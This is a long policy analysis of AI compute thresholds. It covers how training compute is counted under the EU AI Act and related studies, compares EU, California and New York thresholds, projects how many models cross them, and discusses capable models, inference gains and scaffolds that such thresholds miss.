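Under the European Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The detailed rules differ from the JRC study on several points.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Does not count if the data is reusable | Counts unless the data is publicly accessible |
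| Training the larger model in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training auxiliary models | Counts only if they and the main model train each other | Does not count |
| Merging separately trained models | Shared training counts once, and each model's further training is added | Training of all the combined models counts |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | Only the largest existing model counts | Training of all the combined models counts |
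| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Do not count | Do not count if they only taught the developers something |
| Safety tests | Do not count | Do not count |

The rule on synthetic data can make a large difference to the total. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 for training. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. Suppose the model generates its own samples and they are all equally long. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six, so generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on 10 of them takes another 60. The total is 260 units, more than four times the result of applying the formula only to the samples the developer kept.

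The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. This creates an odd incentive, since a company could apparently lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out all reusable synthetic data, partly to avoid putting companies that generate their own at a disadvantage to those that buy it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with Recital 111, which mentions synthetic data generation. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts even if the data comes from a supplier, but the buyer may not know how much compute the supplier used.

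Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total, although the student may acquire much of the teacher's ability. It also excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models, which help to train the main model, for example by scoring its answers.

Two reasonable rules for counting the compute used to train a merged model can give very different totals. Suppose a developer joins ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, because they argue that joining models mostly combines abilities they already have. The total would then be 10^25 FLOP, which is not over the AI Act's threshold because the Act requires more than that. The Commission's wording suggests adding all ten, for a total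 of 10^26. The researchers admit that under their rule a company could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they had seen no evidence of this.

Exclusions make the hardware method harder to use because a company that runs safety tests and training on the same chips must keep separate records of each. For this reason, Erben and colleagues, who prefer the hardware method for regulation, advise against definitions that exclude specific techniques.

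The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office has also published answers to frequently asked questions about compute thresholds and modified models, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

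### When another company modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, training by the original developer always counts as part of the same model, even after release. Another company becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of significant change.

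The limit is relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one. A fixed limit would therefore cover minor changes to large models but exclude major changes to small ones.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that fine-tuned the model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be well below this and would not become a provider. A company that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would become one. Because the original model is over the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission would presume that the new version also has high-impact capabilities. The company would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

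If a company does not know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. For an original model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed this limit, although it had done the same work. Companies that modify models therefore benefit when the original developers publish their training compute.

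The rule also leaves a gap just below the main threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it further with another 2 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 takes the model over the threshold. If a different company does the same further training, it does not become a provider, because it has used less than a third of the original compute. The original developer's total remains at 9 × 10^24, so neither company automatically acquires the extra duties. The Commission could still intervene, since it describes the one-third figure as indicative.

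### Pre-training alone or every stage

In 2024 Heim and Koessler favoured counting pre-training only. Recital 111 is broader, and so is the 2025 JRC study, which Heim co-wrote.

There was a good practical case for the narrow count. Developers plan pre-training in advance, and the later stages used to take so little compute that leaving them out hardly affected the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on selected examples took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. The two counting methods usually differ by much more than that. A narrow count also avoids most of the disputes about synthetic data and auxiliary models.

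Reinforcement learning has weakened this case. In this form of post-training, the model attempts many tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) call it central to training language models and say compute budgets for it are rising rapidly. Erben and colleagues write that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, before developers moved so much compute into post-training.

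OpenAI may be the clearest example. Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim in the industry newsletter *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. If they are right, counting only pre-training compute would have given several generations of OpenAI's flagship models the same total, even though their abilities rose considerably.

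A threshold that counted only pre-training compute would also be easy to evade. A developer could stop pre-training at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and spend another 8 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the model would remain below a threshold of 10^25.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may not keep rising at its recent pace. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that it grew so fast because it started from a very low base. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase would make total training compute five and a half times as large. Ord therefore expects such increases to become impractical soon. Even if the share levels off at half, counting only pre-training would omit half the compute.

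Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to measure. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* argued that reinforcement learning uses chips much less fully than pre-training does. If utilisation is 40 per cent in pre-training and 10 per cent in reinforcement learning, and each takes half of the chip time, reinforcement learning accounts for only a fifth of the FLOP. A developer who applied the 40 per cent figure to both stages would overstate the compute used in reinforcement learning fourfold. Another commenter asked why utilisation should be lower if the chips process enough attempts at once. Developers can avoid the problem by measuring utilisation separately for each stage.

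The broad count is now the better choice because it still works when developers move compute from one stage to another. But it treats every operation as equally valuable, when some improve a model much more than others. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, further training with about 2 per cent of the original compute raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent. If developers report compute for each stage as well as the total, regulators can see where it went and change which stages count without asking for new records.

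## Choosing the compute number

Lawmakers have to choose how much training compute brings a model under a rule, and the right number depends on what they want the rule to do. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as developers train larger ones. If the rule is meant to cover every model with a given ability, the threshold has to fall as training methods improve.

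### The newest models or every capable one

A government that wants early warning of new dangers should look at the models trained with the most compute, since new abilities have usually appeared there first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this case in 2024 and proposed a threshold above GPT-4's training compute but below what people then expected for GPT-5. Companies would test every model above the threshold for skills such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. If the tests found nothing alarming, the government could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation.

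A government may instead worry about one ability wherever it turns up. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is no safer because ten better models exist. The threshold then has to match the least compute that produces the ability, and that amount keeps shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A year later the start-up Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 came close to GPT-4's performance with 40 per cent of the compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24. If that is right, a threshold of 10^25 would already have missed a model nearly as good as GPT-4. (Epoch itself assumes a slightly higher figure, because Inflection's previous model had used 10^25.)

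A threshold meant to track the largest models quickly diverges from one meant to track a given ability. Erben and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. If it grows 4.5-fold, and the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 and tracks the largest models would reach 2 × 10^26 after two years. One that starts at the same level and tracks the ability would fall to 1.1 × 10^24, about 180 times lower than the first.

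Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold that tracks the largest models. Lowering the threshold would catch many old models that probably pose little risk, so they would do so only as a last resort and use other rules for abilities that have spread to smaller models. The plan's weakness is that most of those other rules don't exist yet. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in the findings that open SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law aims at "the very most advanced" systems and spares smaller companies behind them, but those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

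The EU's AI Act has a similar aim. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard in that definition therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

### The thresholds in law

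The table gives the main compute thresholds that governments have adopted, as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | What counts | Revenue condition | Main duties | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, as an indication | Cumulative training compute | None | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
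| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, as a presumption | Cumulative training compute | None | The duties above, plus notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same dates |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training compute | None | Reports to the federal government | October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
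| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | All: basic report on each new model, incident reports. Large developers: published safety framework, risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Similar to California, with faster incident reports, plus registration and fees for large developers | 1 January 2027 |

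The EU's figure of 10^23 comes from the Commission's guidelines. To count as general-purpose, a model must also be able to do a wide range of tasks, which rules out a system built only for weather forecasting or transcription, as Digital Magazin's *Neu* notes. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to postpone many of its rules for high-risk systems, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the timetable for general-purpose models did not change. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

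The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't escape them by training with whole-number arithmetic. Their lists of what to count include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but don't mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a higher total under the EU's rules, which count the compute used to generate synthetic data, than under California's.

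A company's duties in California and New York depend first on its training compute and then on its revenue. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". Such a developer must publish a short report on each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. It must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

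California's bill originally set the revenue figure at $100 million. Its sponsors raised the figure to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York first defined large developers by their spending on compute, with thresholds of $5 million for a single frontier model and $100 million in total, then adopted California's revenue test (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). Revenue is easier to check than spending on compute, but it is a poor guide to what a company can build. A start-up with billions from investors and almost no sales could train one of the largest models in the world without having to publish a safety plan.

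Congress has not passed a compute threshold. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test every model above 10^26 operations before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, uses the same number. It would require safety plans, incident reports and reviews by independent organisations, and its first version would have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

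All these thresholds are whole powers of ten. There is no scientific reason to choose round numbers, and raising a threshold tenfold can remove most of the models that a rule covers.

### How many models cross each threshold

Epoch AI keeps the fullest public list of large models. By May 2025 it had found at least 324 models that met the lower of the EU's two thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, according to its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and stops around the middle of 2025. Epoch thinks another 22 models probably fall below 10^25 but can't rule out that some exceed it.

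Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch calls the second figure speculative. Brookings describes California's threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs and writes that no current model meets it. That is almost certainly wrong, because Epoch based its Grok-3 estimate on the training time and available hardware, and the estimate would have to be more than four times too high for the model to fall below the threshold.

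Even a careful list depends on what counts as one model. Epoch does not count each fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B separately, but lists OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as three models. If all three share a base model, as Kourabi and Patel claim, the Commission would count them as one.

Forecasts of the number of models differ far more than the counts do. Erben and colleagues fitted two curves to Epoch's data to project how many models would have passed 10^25 by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Including uncertainty, their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. A regulator couldn't tell from that range whether it needed a small team or a large agency. By mid-2025, Epoch had already counted 33 models, more than the lowest projection. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a narrower forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25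 by the end of 2028, which makes the top of the earlier range look much too high.

To estimate how many models would pass 10^26, Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, the chips' price and speed, and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one roughly as they had been since 2010. If past trends continued, about 10 notable models would have passed 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. For the start of 2027, Epoch's pessimistic scenario for AI investment gives about 10 models and its optimistic one about 80. Much of the difference comes from how many companies can afford to stay close to the leader.

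### Whether the EU should move to 10^26

Erben and colleagues advised the EU in 2025 to raise its threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought 10^25 would catch too many, including earlier models that probably pose no systemic risk. They were mainly concerned about the regulator's capacity. Examining a model properly takes scarce experts and a lot of time, so an office with hundreds of models to examine might examine none of them well.

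On Epoch's projections, however, a threshold of 10^26 would serve that aim only briefly. In mid-2025 it would have covered two models with known compute estimates, far fewer than 10. About 20 new models would have crossed it during 2026, which fits the aim, but nearly 70 would cross it each year from 2027 to 2029. Erben and colleagues expected the threshold to be raised regularly for this reason, but the EU would then be choosing a schedule of thresholds rather than a single one.

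They also conceded that 10^25 "may be reasonable" if policymakers want to include a broader range of models. There are good arguments for keeping it. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude 23 of the 25 models on Epoch's list that have a compute estimate, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the leading models of early 2025. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, but it would know less about the model because the developer would no longer have to notify it. Covering a harmless model by mistake is easier to correct, because the Act allows such models to be exempted.

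Ways of improving a model with little compute also weaken the case for 10^26. Erben and colleagues warn that companies might keep one base model and make it much more capable through low-compute post-training, and that compute thresholds would then stop working as a preventive tool. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but even a milder version would be a reason to set the threshold somewhat below the compute used to train the largest models.

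The threshold can also cover more models than the regulator could test itself, because under the AI Act developers evaluate their own models and the Commission can choose which results to examine closely. In August 2026 the Commission asked companies for information about their safety and security measures. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, and it can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts (Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)). Reading replies is much less work than testing models, though, so this doesn't show that the Commission could examine 30 models in depth.

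Lawmakers can also increase that capacity. New York will charge each large developer a share of the full cost of the office that supervises them, according to the New York State Senate's text of the law. Such fees help only if there are enough qualified people to hire. A federal draft from June 2026 would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and given the government's AI testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

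On balance, the EU would do better to keep 10^25 for the legal duties and let the Commission use a higher, adjustable figure to decide which models its staff examine first. That way, developers would not be exempted because the Commission has too few examiners. The drawback is that developers between the two figures, some of them much smaller than Google or OpenAI, would keep preparing evaluations that the Commission might never read closely.

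### A worked example

Suppose that a new regulator in mid-2025 can examine 15 models a year and has to plan its first year from Epoch's list. It first ranks the 25 models that have an estimate:

| Estimated training compute, in 10^25 FLOP | Models |
|---|---|
| More than 10 | Grok-3 (46), Claude Opus 4 (15) |
| More than 4, up to 10 | GPT-4.5 (6.4), Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2), Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0), Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0) |
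| More than 2, up to 4 | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8), GPT-4o (3.8), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), GLM-4-Plus (3.6), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4), Grok-2 (3.0), Doubao-pro (2.5), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2), GPT-4 (2.1), Mistral Large 2 (2.1) |
| 1 to 2 | Nemotron-4 340B (1.8), Claude 3 Opus (1.6), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6), GLM-4 (1.2), Aramco Metabrain (1.1), Mistral Large (1.1), Pangu Ultra (1.1), Inflection-2 (1.0), Inflection-2.5 (1.0) |

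A threshold of 2 × 10^25 would cover 16 of these models, one more than the regulator can handle. Epoch also lists eight models without a compute estimate: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch believes that all eight exceed 10^25 but doesn't say by how much. If they all exceeded 2 × 10^25, the regulator would have 24 models to examine. To be sure of staying within its limit of 15, it needs a threshold that covers at most seven models with estimates. A threshold of 4 × 10^25 covers six, so the total would be at most 14.

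To count the errors, the regulator also has to know which models should be examined. The list has no measure of danger, so suppose the goal is to examine the newest generation, meaning the 12 models announced or released in 2025. An older model above the threshold then counts as overinclusion, and a 2025 model below it counts as underinclusion. The next table gives ranges because eight models have no compute figure, and anywhere from none to all of them could exceed the threshold.

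| Threshold | Models covered | Older models covered needlessly | 2025 models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33 | 21 | 0 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 to 24 | 10 to 13 | 1 to 6 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 6 to 14 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 7 |
| 10^26 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 3 | 5 to 10 |

(The first row includes the two Inflection models, which lie exactly on the threshold. The AI Act would cover them only if they exceeded it.)

Of the four thresholds, 4 × 10^25 suits this regulator best. It stays within the limit of 15 and leads to far fewer needless examinations than 2 × 10^25. At 10^26, the regulator could leave most of its staff idle while missing at least five of the 12 models it was set up to examine.

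The threshold still misclassifies some models. It covers Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in 2023, but misses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model from 2025 that took less compute to train. Release date is also only a rough guide to danger. The example treats OpenAI's o1 as an older model because it was released in late 2024, but o1 was better at hard reasoning problems than Pangu Ultra, which counts as new.

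The purpose affects the totals even more than the guide does. If the government had wanted to examine every model near GPT-4's level, a threshold of 10^25 would have correctly covered most of the 21 older models, while a threshold of 4 × 10^25 would have missed most of them.

Errors in the estimates add to this uncertainty. Where companies publish too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often estimates a language model's compute from its test scores, using the usual relation between the two. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, which would have put the model above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch relied on Anthropic's remarks about the cost of training and got a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, so the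 model could be above or below 4 × 10^25.

### The missing models of 2026

The example uses a list from 2025 because there is no comparable one for the leading closed models of 2026. Companies rarely publish the size of these models, the amount of training data or the chips they used. Epoch's method of estimating training compute from test scores also fails for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on inference compute. Better training methods raise scores without raising compute, so a calculation based on older models would overestimate the training compute of a new one.

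The missing models are also the ones most likely to exceed any threshold. Outsiders can calculate the compute for open models much more easily, because their developers tend to publish the details. A list drawn up today from public information would therefore be most complete for the models the regulator least needs it to cover.

The number from the example is certainly out of date. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the equivalent of 4 × 10^25 in mid-2025 would be about 4 × 10^26 at the end of 2026. But that figure is an extrapolation, and a legislator who wrote it into a statute would be guessing how many models it covered.

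California's law won't fill the gap, because the reports it makes developers publish don't have to state how much compute they used. The European Commission is better placed, because developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and give its AI Office the figure on request. The Commission could repeat the exercise with real totals and publish how many models exceed each possible threshold, without revealing any company's figure.

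## What a compute threshold misses, and which other triggers can cover it

Even if the Commission knew exactly how much compute went into training each model, it would overlook some dangers. A developer with good methods can build a very capable model below the threshold. Users can get more out of a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to work, which the training total doesn't include. Harm can also depend on how many people rely on a model, or on what its developer does with it in private. Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these points and mainly dispute what follows from them.

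### Capable models below the threshold

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the fullest case against the thresholds. Hooker then led the research lab at Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. Much of her evidence is that small models have improved rapidly. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores by models with no more than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. Some small models also beat much larger ones, as when Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

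The gap between the two models is smaller in compute than in parameters, because Llama was trained on far more data. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, which still supports Hooker's argument. But both models were below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the example doesn't show that a small model can match the largest ones of its day.

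Hooker attributes the gains to cleaner data, training on the outputs of stronger models, and better ways of adapting a model for use. Dean Ball added an economic reason in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. US law regulates banks partly by size, which banks generally want to increase, whereas compute is a cost that companies try to reduce even without a legal incentive. However, the leading companies have mostly used their savings to train even better models.

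The Chinese company DeepSeek later provided a better example than Hooker's. It reported that its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If post-training accounted for a fifth of R1's total, as Erben and colleagues estimated, the total was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. Epoch believes that o1 is above that threshold. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that DeepSeek also used chips that complied with US export controls.

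Heim and Koessler reply that a first filter need not be exact. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and assesses it thoroughly only if it does. Compute plays the same part for AI, with capability tests as the second stage. Transformer argues that without a first filter, companies would have to run thousands of expensive tests on models that can be expected to pose no risk, and many start-ups could not afford them.

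Later tests can correct a compute threshold's false alarms, but they are less help with its misses, because nobody has to test a model below the threshold. How much a miss matters depends on what the threshold is for. OpenAI released an early version of o1 four months before DeepSeek released R1, so a government that wanted early warning could have learned from o1 what such models could do. But testing o1 would not have put any safety duties on DeepSeek, which published R1's parameters for anyone to download.

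### Designation and rebuttal in the AI Act

The AI Act lets officials correct the compute threshold in both directions, because the underlying test in Article 51 is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, quotes this passage to explain why a small model that learns from a larger one may still face the extra duties even if it stays under the threshold.

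The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the model's reach among businesses and registered users. The evaluation criterion includes the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. For a model like R1, the Commission could therefore give more weight to test results than to compute.

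Hooker proposed a similar approach, a risk index that combines several measures. Such an index has to weight each measure, and experts would disagree about the weights. Annex XIII sets no weights, which avoids this disagreement and gives the Commission flexibility, but developers can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate their model.

Designation also depends on the Commission noticing the model. Developers below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission, and the Act exempts many open-source models without systemic risk from the duty to keep technical documentation. Efficient models from smaller developers are often open, but the Commission can download and test an open model without the developer's help. The main difficulty is timing, because by then everyone else can download the model too.

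Developers also have a right of rebuttal, which can exempt a model above the 10^25 threshold from the extra duties. When notifying the Commission, a developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer can ask for a new assessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

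A multilingual model could be a good candidate for rebuttal. Hooker notes that each additional language takes more compute, so a single threshold may penalise developers who serve many languages. A model might pass 10^25 because it handles 100 languages moderately well, without being exceptionally good at anything dangerous. The developer, who knows the model best, would have to prepare the evidence. But the developer also has the most to gain from a favourable result, so the Commission needs enough expertise to check the evidence.

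### Small specialised models

Some systems that can do serious harm use hardly any compute. Gupta and Reddie report that the Ukrainian military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest portable computers. They also describe a dataset from China for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied warships. They use the term "LLM Mirage" for the belief that a system's danger depends mainly on its compute.

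Gupta and Reddie mainly criticise US export controls, and their examples are less relevant to laws such as the AI Act, which excludes systems built exclusively for military use. A model that recognises ships also poses a different danger from a general model that could teach an amateur to make a pathogen. Their evidence is a good reason not to use training compute as a measure of AI weapons, but it doesn't show whether compute is a useful first filter for general-purpose models.

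Biology is a harder case, because a specialised biological model may be dangerous in the same way as a general one. The 2023 US executive order tried to cover such models with a lower threshold. Hooker points out that the protein model xTrimoPGLM was about six times over this threshold without seeming clearly riskier than earlier models. The lower threshold also applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences. Meta's science model Galactica-120B could work with such sequences but was trained mostly on other material, so the general threshold applied to it.

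Special thresholds therefore reproduce both kinds of error on a smaller scale, and regulators have to choose and update a number for each field. Training data might be a better trigger. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. A rule for biology could apply to anyone who trains a model on certain data about dangerous pathogens, however much compute they use. Developers know what data they plan to use before training starts. But regulators would need biologists to define the data, and inspectors would need access to training sets that companies regard as trade secrets.

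For most other specialised systems, Heim and Koessler would rely on rules about how people use AI. A hospital or an employer can cause harm with a small model as easily as with a large one, and the regulator that oversees healthcare or employment is better placed to notice that harm.

### Gains after training

OpenAI's o1 surprised people who had expected the next leading model simply to be much larger than GPT-4. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and its results improved when it spent longer on a question. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think that the smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, even though it beat many leading models at programming and mathematics. They are unsure whether o1 itself fell below it.

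A regulator can count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward a threshold, as the Commission does, although Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to yield more ability per operation than pre-training. The compute used for thinking time comes after training and varies by question, so it can't be part of a training total.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, a model trained with between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP could match an unimproved model trained with 10^25. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in a 2024 lecture that reasoning was like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. The two figures differ partly because the gain depends on the task. More reasoning time helps with a mathematics problem, where a model can check its own work, but not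 with a fact that it never learned.

Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe more recent examples. A model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by producing many attempts and repeatedly combining them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A malicious user might therefore get dangerous help from a freely available model without defeating the safeguards on a better one.

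Tools and other software built around a model, known as scaffolds, can also add to its capabilities. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system for cyberattacks around Anthropic's Claude Code. Scaffolds cost little compared with training, and they can spread freely once someone has worked out the design.

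Even among the largest models, training compute no longer rises with every generation. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it expected GPT-6 to take more. A government that had set its threshold just below GPT-4.5's estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to cover OpenAI's next model might have missed GPT-5.

Caputo warned early in 2025 that rules built on pre-training would become less effective if pre-training stopped driving progress. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and argues that training compute does not determine capability for the leading models. He gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that compensates with more inference. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules about models remain relevant, because a better base model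 also benefits more from scaffolds and extra time.

Defenders of compute thresholds have suggested several changes. Heim and Koessler would set the threshold with later improvements in mind and have testers apply those improvements before judging a model's abilities. Transformer suggests counting reinforcement learning or inference compute, or extending a rule to any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It concedes that the last option is "a bit of a fudge", but that option would cover R1 if someone had tested the model.

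### Reporting inference capacity

Inference compute makes a poor threshold for a single model because its developer can't know in advance how much inference users will run. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning to answer a hard question, it uses 10^16 FLOP. A billion such answers would add up to 10^25 FLOP, but so could a much larger number of trivial ones.

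A company's capacity to run models is easier to measure and more informative. The US executive order required reports on computing clusters in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. This threshold was intended for training, but Heim and Koessler note that the same clusters can also run finished models. If such a cluster ran the model above at an average of 10 per cent of its peak speed, it would produce 50 million tokens per second, enough for a million copies each writing 50 tokens per second. A regulator concerned about automated hacking or automated AI research would want to know which companies could run a million copies of their best model.

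Cloud companies could supply much of this information, because they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari cites proposals to make them check customers' identities, keep records and help enforce the rules, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Inference is harder to oversee this way than training, because a large training run has one identifiable customer and lasts for weeks, while inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated automatically by other programs. Monitoring individual requests would also reveal what people ask. Reports of total capacity avoid most of that intrusion, but they don't show whether the chips are running a dangerous model or a harmless one.

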